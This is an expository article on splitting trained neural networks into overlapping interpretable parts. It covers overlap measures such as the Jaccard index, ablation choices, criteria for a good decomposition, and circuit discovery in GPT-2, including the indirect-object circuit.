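# Splitting neural networks into overlapping interpretable parts: the conditions to meet and the architectures that fail them

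## What it means to split a network into overlapping parts

Decomposing a neural network means dividing it, after training, into parts that a person can study one at a time. This is done mainly in mechanistic interpretability, a branch of AI research that tries to explain what a network does by the computations inside it. Developers design the training procedure but not the mechanism it produces, so a finished network comes with no description of how it works. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) sets out three steps for recovering one by reverse engineering. Researchers break the network into simpler parts, form hypotheses about what each part does and how the parts work together, and test those hypotheses. If a test fails, they have to revise either the hypothesis or the split.

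A network is hard to split because a computation usually spreads over many pieces of it, and the same piece usually serves several computations. Parts that match the computations will therefore tend to overlap. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea that a concept can be spread over several units to 1986 work by Geoffrey Hinton and others.

### Weights, activations and architectural units

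A network turns an input into an output through a series of layers. Training adjusts the network's weights, which are numbers that stay fixed afterwards. Each input then produces its own set of numbers inside the network, called activations. In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, Olah (2022) compares the weights to a compiled program and the activations to the computer's memory while the program runs. A single weight describes how one activation affects a later one, so understanding what the weight is for requires knowing what both activations stand for.

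A neuron computes a weighted sum of activations from the layer before it and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. A common choice is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which returns the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise:

*a* = max(0, *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ + *b*)

Here the *x*'s are the earlier activations, the *w*'s are the weights, and *b* is a learned constant. An earlier neuron excites the later one if the weight between them is positive and inhibits it if the weight is negative. In convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition, the same neuron repeats at every position of the image, and its copies together form a channel.

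Most current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a list of numbers for each, which the layers update by addition. This running sum is called the residual stream, and describing transformers in terms of it goes back to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). Two kinds of component read from the stream and add their results to it. An attention head moves information between tokens, for example from a name early in a sentence to the place where the model has to repeat it. An MLP block (multilayer perceptron) works on each token separately. It has a layer of neurons and a further set of weights that converts their activations into an update to the stream. As *Weight Patching* (2026) sets out, each neuron contributes its own term, which is its activation multiplied by a fixed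 row of weights, so heads and individual neurons all add to the same sum. Any component's output can therefore reach every later component, which makes the network harder to split.

Architectural units are the pieces that a network's architecture defines, such as neurons, channels, heads and MLP blocks. They differ greatly in size. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) count 234 heads and MLP blocks in the smallest of their main models, Gemma 2 2B, and 1,188 in the largest, Qwen3 4B. Their main models have between 229,376 and 350,208 MLP neurons each.

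To find out whether a unit matters, researchers ablate it by setting its output to zero, or to a neutral value such as its average over many inputs, and run the network again. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) contrasts ablation, which shows what would have happened without a head, with visualising the head's attention, which shows what it attended to. Removing enough units of any sort will damage a network, so Li and Subramani also ablate a random set with the same number of heads and blocks, and count only the extra damage from ablating the chosen set. If accuracy falls by 40 points without a chosen set of fifty units and by 35 points without a random fifty, the extra damage is only five points.

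### Why researchers want parts

A network's input has many dimensions, and the volume of the input space grows exponentially with their number, so no one could examine the network's behaviour case by case. Olah observes that programmers face the same problem with ordinary software and get around it by reading the code, which is long but finite. They can understand the code because the program's memory is divided into variables, each with its own meaning. He concludes that interpretability needs a similar way to break activations into pieces that a person can understand independently.

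Lee, Seong and colleagues (2026) approach the question from software engineering in *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks*. An engineer can verify, repair or reuse one component of a modular program without going through all the others, and Lee and colleagues would like to do the same with a network. The parts can only be partly isolated, because parts that exchanged nothing would not make up one system. Olah thinks that understandable variables make reverse engineering possible, and that modularity then makes it easier.

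Sharkey and colleagues argue that a network's architectural units don't work as its parts, because single neurons and attention heads respond to several unrelated things and whole layers are too coarse. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) question whether a network has one correct split at all. Biologists describe an animal as organs, cells or molecules, and none of these is the one true description. Which is useful depends on the purpose. Similarly, a researcher who wants to control a model's outputs may need a different split from one who wants to detect deception.

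The definition of a part should leave open what a part consists of. A decomposition is a set of parts that together account for the network's computation, and a part is any member of that set. The support of a part is the set of architectural units or weights it uses.

### Partitions and covers

A cover of a network is a set of parts in which every unit belongs to at least one part and may belong to several. A partition is a cover in which every unit belongs to exactly one part. For example, in a layer of six neurons, the sets {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5, 6} form a partition. The sets {1, 2, 3, 4} and {3, 4, 5, 6} form a cover but not a partition, because neurons 3 and 4 belong to both.

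If a decomposition has *K* parts and each uses a fraction *p* of the units, the average unit belongs to *Kp* parts, so a partition is impossible when *Kp* exceeds 1. For example, if ten parts each need half of the network, the average unit belongs to five parts, but a partition into ten equal parts would give each only a tenth of the units. When two computations use the same neuron, a partition has to assign it to one and leave the other incomplete.

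A cover has the opposite weakness of permitting too much. Lee and colleagues point out that a cover made of several copies of the entire network would reproduce its predictions perfectly. Every unit would then belong to every part, and the network would be no easier to understand. A useful cover must therefore meet further conditions.

### Reuse and polysemanticity

Two parts can share a unit for quite different reasons. The classic illustrations come from *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), which studied InceptionV1, an image classifier from the mid-2010s.

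In reuse, the shared unit does the same job for both parts. InceptionV1 contains curve detectors, neurons that respond to curved lines in a particular orientation. Both circle detectors and spiral detectors in later layers take input from them. A part for circles and a part for spirals would overlap in the curve detectors, but a researcher would only need to interpret the curve detectors once.

Similar cases occur in language models. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) compares two tasks. In one, the model completes a sentence with the name of the indirect object, the person who receives something. In the other, it gives the colour of one of several objects described earlier in the text. The two tasks use mostly the same components; Li and Subramani put the overlap at 78% of the attention heads in GPT-2 Medium.

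A polysemantic shared unit has unrelated functions and means something different in each part. Olah and colleagues describe a neuron in InceptionV1, labeled 4e:55, that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cats' legs. They looked for a common property by generating images that excite the neuron as strongly as possible. The images contained eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, but no subtle feature that they all shared.

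The same network shows how such mixtures arise. In one layer, a neuron detects cars by responding to windows above wheels. The next layer has no pure car neuron, and the information about cars is spread over several neurons that mostly respond to dogs. A part for cars and a part for dogs overlap in these neurons, so the same activation can mean "dog" in one picture and "car" in another. Olah and colleagues think this lets the network use fewer neurons, and they call it superposition. Superposition makes the network harder to interpret. If two connected neurons have five meanings each, the single connection between them stands for 25 relations, which a researcher cannot consider one by one.

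Counting the units that parts share does not distinguish reuse from polysemanticity. A researcher also has to examine what a shared unit responds to and what it passes on in each part separately, and check whether the same description fits in every part. Even a reused unit may be uninformative. Li and Subramani found one attention head in the circuits of all six tasks they studied in Llama-3.2-3B, and it directs most of its attention to the marker at the beginning of the text. The head plausibly does the same thing every time, which would make this reuse, but it reveals nothing about how the model solves any of the six tasks. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) leaves a related ambiguity. Both of its tasks have yes-or-no answers, so heads that serve both might be weighing the evidence or might only be preparing the answer.

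Whether two parts overlap also depends on the size of the units. Two tasks may both need the same MLP block but use different neurons inside it, so they overlap at the level of blocks but not neurons. Tasks that share neurons can also be separable when groups of neurons are considered together. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) examines pairs of functions such as syntax and semantics in language models, or content and style in vision models. The functions share neurons but occupy different subspaces, which are sets of directions in the activations, and ablating the subspaces separates them. A high overlap in neurons is therefore weak evidence that two computations are inseparable.

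### Overlap and interaction

Two parts of a network overlap when they share components. Parts that share none can still interact strongly, meaning that one part's output strongly influences what the other does.

Over three layers, InceptionV1 keeps two mirrored pathways, one for dog heads that face left and one for dog heads that face right. At each step each pathway inhibits the other, which sharpens the contrast, and later neurons then respond to a head facing in either direction. If the two pathways are the parts, they share no neurons, but ablating the left one would also remove its inhibition of the right one, which would then behave differently than it does in the intact network. The inhibiting weights run from one pathway to the other, so a researcher who counts supports in weights also has to decide which part those weights belong to.

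Parts can also overlap heavily but interact little. The features for cars and dogs share neurons, but as long as cars and dogs rarely appear in the same image, the network can recover either feature without much interference from the other. The amount of overlap therefore doesn't determine whether two parts can be studied separately. Interaction must be measured separately, usually by ablating one part and observing the effect on the other.

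### The Jaccard index and its chance level

The usual measure of overlap is the Jaccard index. For two supports *A* and *B* it is the number of shared units divided by the number of units that either part uses:

*J*(*A*, *B*) = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|

*J* is 1 for identical supports and 0 for disjoint ones. In the cover of six neurons above, the parts share two neurons and together contain six, so *J* is 2/6, or 0.33.

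Whether 0.33 is a lot depends on how large the parts are, because large sets overlap by accident. Suppose that each unit of the network enters part *A* with probability *p* and, independently, enters part *B* with probability *p*. It enters both with probability *p*². It stays out of both with probability (1 − *p*)², so it enters at least one with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)² = 2*p* − *p*². With many units, the index comes close to the ratio of the two:

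*J* ≈ *p*² / (2*p* − *p*²) = *p* / (2 − *p*)

| Fraction of units in each part | Jaccard index expected by chance |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.0005 |
| 0.01 | 0.005 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 |
| 0.9 | 0.82 |

If the parts keep different fractions *p* and *q* of the layer, the chance level is *pq* / (*p* + *q* − *pq*). In the six-neuron example, each part keeps two thirds of the layer, so their overlap of 0.33 is below the 0.5 expected from random sets of that size.

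Ecologists have met this problem when using the index to test whether two species tend to live in the same places. *Statistical analysis of co-occurrence patterns in microbial presence-absence datasets* criticises a standard test that always takes 0.33 as the chance level. That figure is correct only if each species occupies half of the sites, which is not the case in most comparisons. Similarly, an index of 0.33 is no evidence of a relation between two subnetworks that each keep half of the weights, but it is more than six times the chance level for two sets that each hold a tenth of the units.

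The check is even simpler for sets of a fixed size, because two random sets of *K* units out of *N* share *K*²/*N* units on average. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) picks *K* close to the square root of *N*, so that chance accounts for about one shared attention head. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) selects the top 0.1% of neurons for each task, which is between 1,311 and 2,523 neurons depending on the model. Two tasks would share one to three of these neurons by chance, and an index of 0.05 would be a hundred times the chance level.

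These figures hold only if every unit is equally likely to enter a part, which is often false. In Li and Subramani's study of Llama-3.2-3B, MLP blocks make up about 4% of the units but up to 41% of a task's circuit. A network with roughly those proportions might have 28 blocks and 672 heads. If two circuits each contain all 28 blocks and 42 heads drawn independently at random, each holds a tenth of the units, so the simple formula gives an expected overlap of 0.05. But the circuits share the 28 blocks and two or three heads, out of about 109 units in all, so their overlap is about 0.28. For a fair baseline, the random sets should have the same mix of unit types as the parts being compared, and preferably come from the same layers.

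The Jaccard index also does not show differences in size. If a part of ten units lies wholly inside a part of a hundred, their index is only 0.1, so it helps to state what fraction of each part is also in the other. These fractions are easy to confuse with the index. Two circuits of equal size that share 78% of their heads have a Jaccard index of 0.78 / (2 − 0.78), or about 0.64.

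## The conditions a decomposition should meet

A decomposition can do well on almost any single criterion and still explain nothing, so researchers need several. The parts should reproduce the network (faithfulness), and only a few of them should be needed for any one input (minimality). Each part should be simple and clearly smaller than the whole network. Different parts should use mostly different units, or at least matter to different tasks, and little information should pass between them. The same units should recur across inputs from the same task (consistency), and running the decomposition procedure again should give the same parts (reproducibility).

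### Faithfulness

To test whether a circuit is faithful, researchers keep its units, ablate everything else and compare the output with that of the intact network. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) applies this test to the circuit in GPT-2 that completes a sentence with the indirect object. If John gives something to Mary, the model should score "Mary" above "John" as the next word. The measure of faithfulness is the gap between the two scores under ablation, as a percentage of the gap in the intact model. If the gap is four points in the intact model and three with the circuit alone, the circuit recovers 75%.

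The whole network recovers 100%, and so does any collection of complete copies. Averages can also mislead. Miller and colleagues found that scores for this circuit varied widely between prompts, and a few reached tens of thousands of percent. A circuit that recovers 20% on half the prompts and 180% on the rest averages 100% without matching the model on any of them. Lee and colleagues look for disagreement on inputs so close to a decision boundary that a small change flips the predicted class, because disagreement is most likely there.

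For methods that split the weights, the condition also requires the components to add up to the network's weights. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) trains its components to do this by minimising the average squared difference between each weight and the corresponding sum. This requirement is also useless on its own, because anyone can meet it exactly by splitting each weight at random into a thousand numbers that add up to it.

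### What replaces an ablated unit

Researchers can ablate a unit by setting it to zero, its mean, its value on another input (resampling), or whichever value they find most harms the model's performance. These choices often lead to different conclusions about the same unit.

Suppose a unit outputs 5 on every input of a task, and a later layer depends on that 5. Setting the unit to zero ruins the result, so the unit appears essential. Replacing its output with its mean, or with its output on another input of the task, changes nothing because both values are also 5, so the unit appears irrelevant.

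Miller and colleagues describe such a case in a tiny transformer whose weights were compiled from a known algorithm rather than trained. At each position in a text, the model computes what share of the characters so far are x's. One of its connections supplies only the position, which doesn't vary between inputs. The connection is part of the circuit under zero ablation, which destroys that information, but not under resampling, which leaves it intact. Earlier work had graded three automatic circuit finders against the zero-ablation circuit, although all three used or approximated resampling, and none fully recovered it. Miller and colleagues graded them against the resampling circuit instead and had all three ablate connections. All three then recovered the circuit perfectly.

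The choice of ablation therefore partly defines the task. To name the indirect object, GPT-2 has to work out that a name comes next and then decide which name. Zero ablation removes both pieces of information, so a faithful circuit has to include the parts that compute each. Mean ablation over similar sentences preserves the first, because a name comes next in all of them. The researchers who found the circuit used mean ablation at particular positions in the text and reported a score of 87%. Miller and colleagues varied the details and got scores above 100% and below 0% for the same circuit.

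Another weakness of zero ablation is that a head's output is never exactly zero in training, so some of the damage may come from giving later layers unfamiliar input (Huang, 2026, *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*). Coding errors can matter even more. Huang found that in an existing program, the command to zero one head instead zeroed a slice of the layer's output after the layer had mixed all its heads. On a copying task in GPT-2 small, the results of this faulty ablation had almost no correlation with those of a correct one (0.06), and the two shared none of their top five heads.

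The search for the most damaging replacement is meant to catch parts whose effects cancel. If one part raises an output by 3 and another lowers it by 3, removing both changes nothing. A test that removes all the supposedly unnecessary parts together would therefore discard both, even though removing either one alone moves the output by 3. To prevent this, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, require that removing the unnecessary parts in any combination, wholly or partly, leaves the output unchanged. There are too many combinations to try, so they search for the ones that change the output most. The result depends on the length of the search, with a divergence from the original model's output of 0.8 after 20 steps and 25 after 160. They doubt that complete robustness would be desirable.

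### Random sets of the same size

Comparing the chosen components with random sets of the same size can strengthen a finding. Huang chose five heads on one half of the examples of the copying task and ablated them on the other half. The log-probability of the right answer fell by 0.41 on average, equivalent to multiplying the probability by about 0.66. Ablating random sets of five heads lowered it by 0.03 on average, and random sets from the same layers as the chosen heads lowered it by 0.05. None of the 1,000 sets of either kind did as much damage as the chosen heads. *Rewired or Gated?* (2026), which studies how models handle a conflict between the prompt and what they have learned, reports a similar contrast. Ablating the selected context heads changed its outcome measure by −0.31 to −0.83, while ablating random sets from the same half of the network changed it by −0.03 to +0.02 on average.

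The control can also overturn a finding. In Li and Subramani's experiments, ablating the circuit for Boolean logic did little more harm than ablating its random control.

Beating random sets is easy, however, because most of them contain little that the task needs. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compares each of 75 circuits with 100 random sets of connections of the same size, and all 75 beat every random set, so this control cannot separate the better circuits from the worse ones. It also does not account for the search that produced the circuit, and anyone who tries many heads will find some that look useful by chance. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* uses a stricter control, which repeats the whole selection procedure after swapping labels within pairs of examples. Even a set that passes this control may not be minimal or the only one that would work.

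Controls are useful only if ablation can change the metric. GPT-2 small gets none of Huang's arithmetic questions right, so its accuracy on them cannot fall no matter which heads one ablates. The log-probability of the right answer can still fall, so it is the better measure here.

### Minimality, simplicity and size

Minimality requires that any one input need as few parts as possible. The test is to fix a level of faithfulness and count the parts, or the connections, needed to reach it. The result can depend on the level chosen, so a claim that one circuit is smaller than another means little without that level. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) compares ordinary models with models trained on inputs altered to cause mistakes. At low to moderate levels of faithfulness, the altered training made the indirect-object circuit no smaller.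 In the main pair of models, the circuit in the model with altered training had a quarter as many connections as the ordinary model's at 90% faithfulness, and an eighth as many at 95%.

A decomposition whose only part is the whole network satisfies minimality perfectly, since every input needs exactly one part. A lookup table with one part for each input does too. Sharkey and colleagues note that dictionaries of features approach such a lookup table as researchers make them larger and sparser, and that the result is clearly less interpretable.

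To rule out a single large part, Bushnaq and colleagues also require each part to be simple, with as little computational machinery as possible. One can measure simplicity by counting a part's units or weights, or by the rank of its weight matrix. A rank-one matrix responds to a single direction in the incoming activations and outputs a single direction to the next layer. Simplicity alone would allow a worthless decomposition that makes every weight a separate part, leaving a person with millions of parts to put together. Rank is also an imperfect measure of simplicity, because several unrelated mechanisms can add up to a rank-one matrix, and Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs of parts that did two unrelated jobs.

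Minimality favours a few large parts and simplicity favours many small ones, so a decomposition has to be judged on both.

The size condition concerns each part's share of the network. Lee and colleagues require every part to leave out at least a fraction *η* of the units:

|*S*ₖ| / |*S*| ≤ 1 − *η*

*S*ₖ is the support of part *k* and *S* is the set of all units. The condition excludes complete copies, but with *η* at 0.05 it admits near copies. In a network of 100 units, twenty parts that each omit a different five units would all pass. Random halves of the network would also pass, even with a much stricter *η*.

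### Overlap and specificity

A limit on overlap excludes the near copies. Any two of those twenty parts share 90 units out of 100, so their Jaccard index is 0.9, and a cap of 0.5 would reject them. The test computes the index for every pair and compares it with the level expected by chance. A random partition passes with an index of zero, although its parts are unrelated to what the network computes.

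Specificity concerns effects instead of membership: removing a part should harm its own task more than others. Li and Subramani measure it with the specificity gap. Let Δ(*A*, *B*) be the drop in accuracy on task *A* after someone ablates the circuit for task *B*. Then

gap(*A*) = Δ(*A*, *A*) − average of Δ(*A*, *B*) over all other tasks *B*

If ablating task *A*'s own circuit lowers its score by 60 points and ablating the other circuits lowers it by 20 points on average, the gap is 40 points.

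Huang instead keeps the heads fixed and compares their effect on two tasks. This comparison needs random sets of heads as a control, because one task may be more fragile than the other. In GPT-2 small, the five heads reduced log-probability by 0.14 more on copying than on arithmetic, but about 8% of random sets showed at least as large a difference. In a larger rerun, the difference shrank to 0.06, and about 27% of random sets matched it. The same test did find task-specific heads in DistilGPT2, a smaller related model. The heads in GPT-2 small clearly matter for copying, but there is no good evidence that they matter specifically for copying.

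A highly specific part can still be uninformative. For example, a part might contain only the final weights that raise the scores of a task's possible answers. Removing it would ruin performance on that task and have little effect on most others, but the part would reveal nothing about how the network chooses between the answers.

### An example with six hidden units

Suppose a network has six hidden units. Task A uses units 1 to 3, task B uses units 3 to 5, and each task fails if any of its units is missing. Unit 6 is idle, but a cover must include every unit, so unit 6 forms a part of its own that neither task needs. Unit 3 is the difficult one to place because both tasks need it.

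| | Unit 3 in A's part only | Unit 3 in both parts | Unit 3 as a shared part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts, apart from {6} | {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5} | {1, 2, 3}, {3, 4, 5} | {1, 2}, {3}, {4, 5} |
| Highest overlap | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Parts that task A needs | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Parts that task B needs | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Removal harms both tasks | {1, 2, 3} | {1, 2, 3} and {3, 4, 5} | {3} |
| Removal harms one task | {4, 5} | none | {1, 2} and {4, 5} |

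Giving unit 3 to A alone leaves no overlap, but B's part no longer works by itself and removing A's part breaks both tasks. The parts would look cleanly separated in the table of supports, but an ablation would show that they aren't.

With unit 3 in both parts, each part performs its task alone, and each task needs only one part. The overlap is 0.2, below the average of about 0.37 for two random sets of three units out of six. But neither part is specific. Adding the idle unit to A's part would lower the overlap to 1/6, or about 0.17, because the union would grow while the shared set stayed the same. Since adding useless units lowers the overlap, a cap on overlap needs to be paired with a check for unnecessary units.

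Making unit 3 a separate part isolates what the tasks share. This is the most informative split if the tasks reuse the unit for the same job. If the unit is polysemantic, none of the three options gives it a single explanation, so the researcher needs parts that divide the unit itself, such as directions in activation space or components of the weights.

The same construction removes overlap from any cover. For each unit, we list the parts that contain it, then group units with identical lists. The groups are disjoint, and every original part is a union of some of them. With *k* parts, there are 2ᵏ possible lists. The empty list cannot occur in a cover, so there are at most 2ᵏ − 1 groups, and never more groups than units. Li and Subramani divide pairs of circuits this way, into a shared core and two remainders, to find which piece matters to which task.

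Parts made of whole units can always be regrouped so that they don't overlap, so a lack of overlap is no evidence that the network is modular. The number of groups grows quickly with the number of parts. Two parts become up to three groups, but six become up to 63, which raises the number of pairs that might interact from 15 to as many as 1,953. Most of these groups no longer perform any task alone. Regrouping doesn't work for components that divide the value of a single weight between them, because grouping whole weights would merge what the decomposition had separated.

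### Narrow interfaces

Refining a cover replaces shared units with information passed between parts. An interface is everything that one part passes to another, and it is narrow if a few numbers are enough to describe it. To test this, a researcher can replace what passes between two parts with a short summary and check whether the network's output stays the same. The intervention should act on the connections between the parts. Miller and colleagues explain that ablating a connection changes what only one later unit receives, whereas ablating a unit affects every later unit that receives its output. The undivided network passes the test trivially because it has only one part and therefore no interfaces.

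Interfaces between parts should be narrow because people can read a part separately only if they can take its inputs as given. A part that receives three on/off signals from elsewhere has eight possible input cases, and a part that receives thirty has over a billion. With that many cases, the reader has to study the parts that sent the signals, which defeats the purpose of splitting the network. Narrow interfaces also help with repairs, because an engineer can rewrite the inside of a part as long as it still sends the same signals. And if several parts use the same format for their signals, a researcher who understands the format can read the signals from all of those parts.

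A message between parts can be short and still unreadable. Twenty on/off facts can be encoded as one whole number between 0 and 1,048,575, but someone who sees the number 618,204 learns nothing without the code. Fifty separate signals with plain meanings, such as "the subject is plural", would make a wider interface but a more readable one. Messages between parts must therefore also have a short description, at least approximately, in human concepts. According to the natural abstraction hypothesis, very different learners arrive at the same high-level concepts. If that is right, parts with narrow interfaces might exchange those concepts, which would meet both requirements. This connection is only a conjecture, so for now a researcher has to check for readability separately.

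How much the interfaces matter depends on how one simplifies the network. The essay *Subsets and quotients in interpretability* uses two ideas from mathematics. A subset keeps some elements of a collection and drops the rest. A quotient keeps them all but groups them into classes and ignores the differences within each class. In the example above, the groups of units with identical lists form a quotient.

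A subset explanation describes a small part of the network in full, as the work on the indirect-object circuit does. A quotient explanation describes the whole network roughly. One example is the account of image classifiers in which early layers detect curves and other simple shapes, and later layers combine them into objects. If the network computes *f*, a subset explanation predicts *f*(*x*) accurately for some inputs *x*. A quotient explanation predicts *q*(*f*(*x*)) for every input, where *q* keeps only certain properties of the output.

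The most important conditions for a subset are specificity and faithfulness on the chosen inputs. A quotient discards the inside of every part, leaving mostly the interfaces, so it explains very little if they are unreadable. The essay recommends combining the two by first dividing a network into modules and then studying each in detail, so that many researchers can work in parallel. This requires interfaces narrow enough that each researcher can ignore the other modules.

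### Consistency and reproducibility

A part that is meant to explain a task should be at work in most examples of it. Li and Subramani test this by extracting a separate circuit for each example. The task's circuit *S* then consists of the units that appear in at least a chosen fraction of the examples, such as half. For an example with circuit *C*, the reuse is

|*S* ∩ *C*| / |*C*|

and the consistency score is the average over all examples. If 40 of the 50 units in one example's circuit also belong to *S*, its reuse is 0.8. A procedure that returned the first hundred units of the network for every input would score a perfect 1. A low score doesn't always count against a decomposition either, because what looks like one task may be several. Additions with and without carrying might use different units for good reason.

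To test reproducibility, a researcher repeats the procedure with another random seed, sample of data or extraction method, and measures how well the parts match. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) separates this from the question of whether two different versions of a model share a circuit. It compares a model with a version with 75% sparse weights, and finds an overlap of 0.67 between their top ten attention heads. But many heads had identical scores, and the agreement came largely from the procedure always breaking ties in the same way. When ties were broken at random, the overlap fell sharply. Any fixed rule, such as dividing the neurons into blocks by index number, gives perfectly reproducible parts, but those parts may mean nothing.

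Changing the extraction method is a harder test. Li and Subramani scored components with two methods, and the resulting circuits for the same task had a Jaccard index of only 0.23. With one of the methods, the circuits for two different tasks had an index of 0.56, so the choice of method affected the circuit more than the choice of task did. A stable ranking can also fail to identify specific heads. Huang's ranking of all 144 heads was nearly identical on both halves of the data (a correlation of 0.97), but the top heads were not reliably specific.

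Sharkey and colleagues consider it a defect that learned features depend on the data used to find them, at least if the features are supposed to be the network's fundamental units. Williams and colleagues doubt that there is a single true decomposition and find such variation less troubling. They would judge a decomposition by how well it supports understanding, prediction and intervention. This is a good reason to use different decompositions for different purposes, but it does not justify a result that changes with the random seed or the handling of ties, which have nothing to do with the purpose.

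### Capping overlap or charging for it

Researchers disagree about how to treat parts that share units. Lee and colleagues cap the Jaccard index of every pair, alongside their conditions on faithfulness and size. Bushnaq and colleagues let components share any number of units, and they group small components into larger ones by minimising a description length, the amount of information needed to write the account down. Sharkey and colleagues also suggest that a short description may be a better target than sparsity.

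Suppose that, in the six-unit network, explaining what a unit does takes ten words and referring to an explanation given elsewhere takes one. If unit 3 does the same job in both tasks, describing two self-contained parts means explaining it twice, which takes 60 words in total. Making it a shared part reduces the total to 52 words, with 50 for the five active units and two for the references. If unit 3 does unrelated jobs in the two tasks, it needs two explanations either way, so the total is still 60 words with overlapping parts and 62 with a shared part. A shared part therefore gives the shorter description when unit 3 is reused, and overlapping parts do when it is polysemantic. The Jaccard index is 0.2 in both cases, so it does not distinguish them.

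A cap on overlap can clearly show that a network does not decompose. If two tasks each need 90 units out of 100, their parts must share at least 80, and no faithful pair of parts can meet a cap of 0.5. Lee and colleagues would conclude that the network does not decompose at that setting. Minimising description length always yields some shortest account, so reaching a negative verdict means comparing its length with that of an account of the undivided network. The length also depends on the language of the description, and Bushnaq and colleagues ask what kind of description one should minimise.

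For someone who only wants to read the network, penalizing overlap seems better than capping it, because a shared unit with one stable meaning adds almost no work for the reader. Shared units matter more to an engineer who wants to delete or repair a part, since changing them can affect another task. But even a cap of zero would not prevent this. When unit 3 belongs only to A's part, the two parts are disjoint, yet deleting A's part still breaks task B, and only a test of specificity would reveal the damage.

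## Circuits of attention heads and neurons, and how much they share

A circuit is a subset of a network's units, with their connections, that researchers think produces one behaviour. They usually search for each circuit separately, so two circuits can share units. Whether circuits overlap, and what the overlap means, depends a good deal on the search method.

### How to find a circuit

To find a circuit, researchers start with a task whose answer is short and easy to check, such as a sum. They write many clean prompts and pair each with a similar, corrupted prompt that has a different answer. In activation patching, they run the model on both prompts, then repeat the clean run with one unit's activation copied in from the corrupted run. If the right answer becomes less likely, the unit carries information that differs between the two prompts.

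A patched unit can affect the output through any of the units after it. Path patching holds most later units at their original values, so the change reaches only the receivers the researcher has chosen. This shows which units influence each other directly.

The choice of corrupted prompt determines what the search can find. For example, one can corrupt a multiple-choice prompt by reordering the options so that the right letter changes. The question and the facts needed to answer it stay the same, so the search favours units that track the right option's position over units that recall the facts.

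Patching needs a separate run for every unit. That is manageable for the 144 heads of GPT-2 small but not for 350,000 neurons on a thousand prompts. Attribution patching estimates all the effects together from the gradient, which gives the change in the model's score per small change in an activation:

estimated effect = (*a*′ − *a*) · ∂*L*/∂*a*

Here *a* is the unit's activation on the clean prompt, *a*′ is its activation on the corrupted prompt, and *L* is the log-probability of the right answer. If the activation goes from 2 to 0 and the gradient is 0.5, the estimated effect is −1.

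The estimate fails when the gradient at the clean prompt differs from the typical gradient between the two prompts. Suppose *L* rises one for one with the activation until the activation reaches 1, and is flat after that. At an activation of 2, the gradient is zero, so the estimate is zero, but lowering the activation to 0 would lower *L* by 1. Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) averages the gradient over several points between the two prompts. With five points at activations of 0, 0.4, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.6, the average gradient is 0.6 and the estimate is −1.2, much closer to the true change of −1. Relevance patching (RelP) also multiplies the gradient by the change in activation, but it computes the gradient as if certain quantities, such as the attention patterns, were constants.

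The researcher then keeps the units or connections with the highest scores and tests them by ablation, because the scores are only estimates. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports the faithfulness of indirect-object circuits in GPT-2 made up of the 5% of connections that scored highest under plain attribution patching. The circuits scored between −0.85 and 0.40 on the same wordings used to find them, on the usual scale where the intact model scores 1.

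### The indirect-object circuit

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found the best-known circuit in *Interpretability in the Wild*, which studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The model scores "Mary" above "John" 99.3% of the time. They used path patching to trace the circuit backwards from the output, one stage at a time. Their corrupted prompts used three unrelated names, so that no name occurred twice.

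By patching the paths that lead into the output, Wang and colleagues found three heads in late layers that attend to "Mary" and copy it, which they called name movers. To check that these heads copy names in general, they calculated what each head would output if it attended fully to a given name. That name was among the five highest-scoring words more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

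They next looked for heads that affect where the name movers attend, and found four that steer them away from "John". Those four depend on earlier heads that detect the repetition of "John". The model therefore finds the names, discards the repeated one and outputs the other. The full circuit has 26 heads in seven classes. Some lower the score of the right name, and others are backups that take over when the name movers are missing.

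Wang and colleagues judged the circuit by three criteria, one of which was faithfulness. The intact model's average score gap between the two names was 3.56, and the circuit's gap differed from that by 0.46, which gives the figure of 87%.

Completeness requires the circuit to contain everything the model uses for the task. Suppose a model runs two identical mechanisms side by side and either one is enough. A circuit with only one of them would be faithful but incomplete. To detect this, one removes the same set of heads *K* from the circuit *C* and from the whole model *M*, and compares the score gaps *F* that are left:

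incompleteness = |*F*(*C* without *K*) − *F*(*M* without *K*)|

The differences were small when *K* was a random set or a whole class of heads. But the circuit is far from complete, because a search that added heads to *K* one at a time to maximize the difference found a difference of 3.09, or 87% of the original gap.

Minimality has a narrower meaning here than in the previous section. It requires every head in the circuit to matter, even if only after certain other heads are removed. All 26 heads met this requirement, though some had an effect of only about 1% of the original gap.

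Wang and colleagues also tried a simpler circuit that left out the backup heads and the heads that oppose the right answer. Its score gap was within 0.1 of the model's, so on faithfulness alone it would have beaten the fuller circuit. But removing random sets or whole classes of heads easily showed that it was incomplete.

If the model relies on repetition, as the proposed mechanism implies, mentioning Mary a second time should cause more errors. The model rated "John", the wrong answer, above "Mary" 23% of the time when an extra sentence was about Mary and 0.4% of the time when it was about John.

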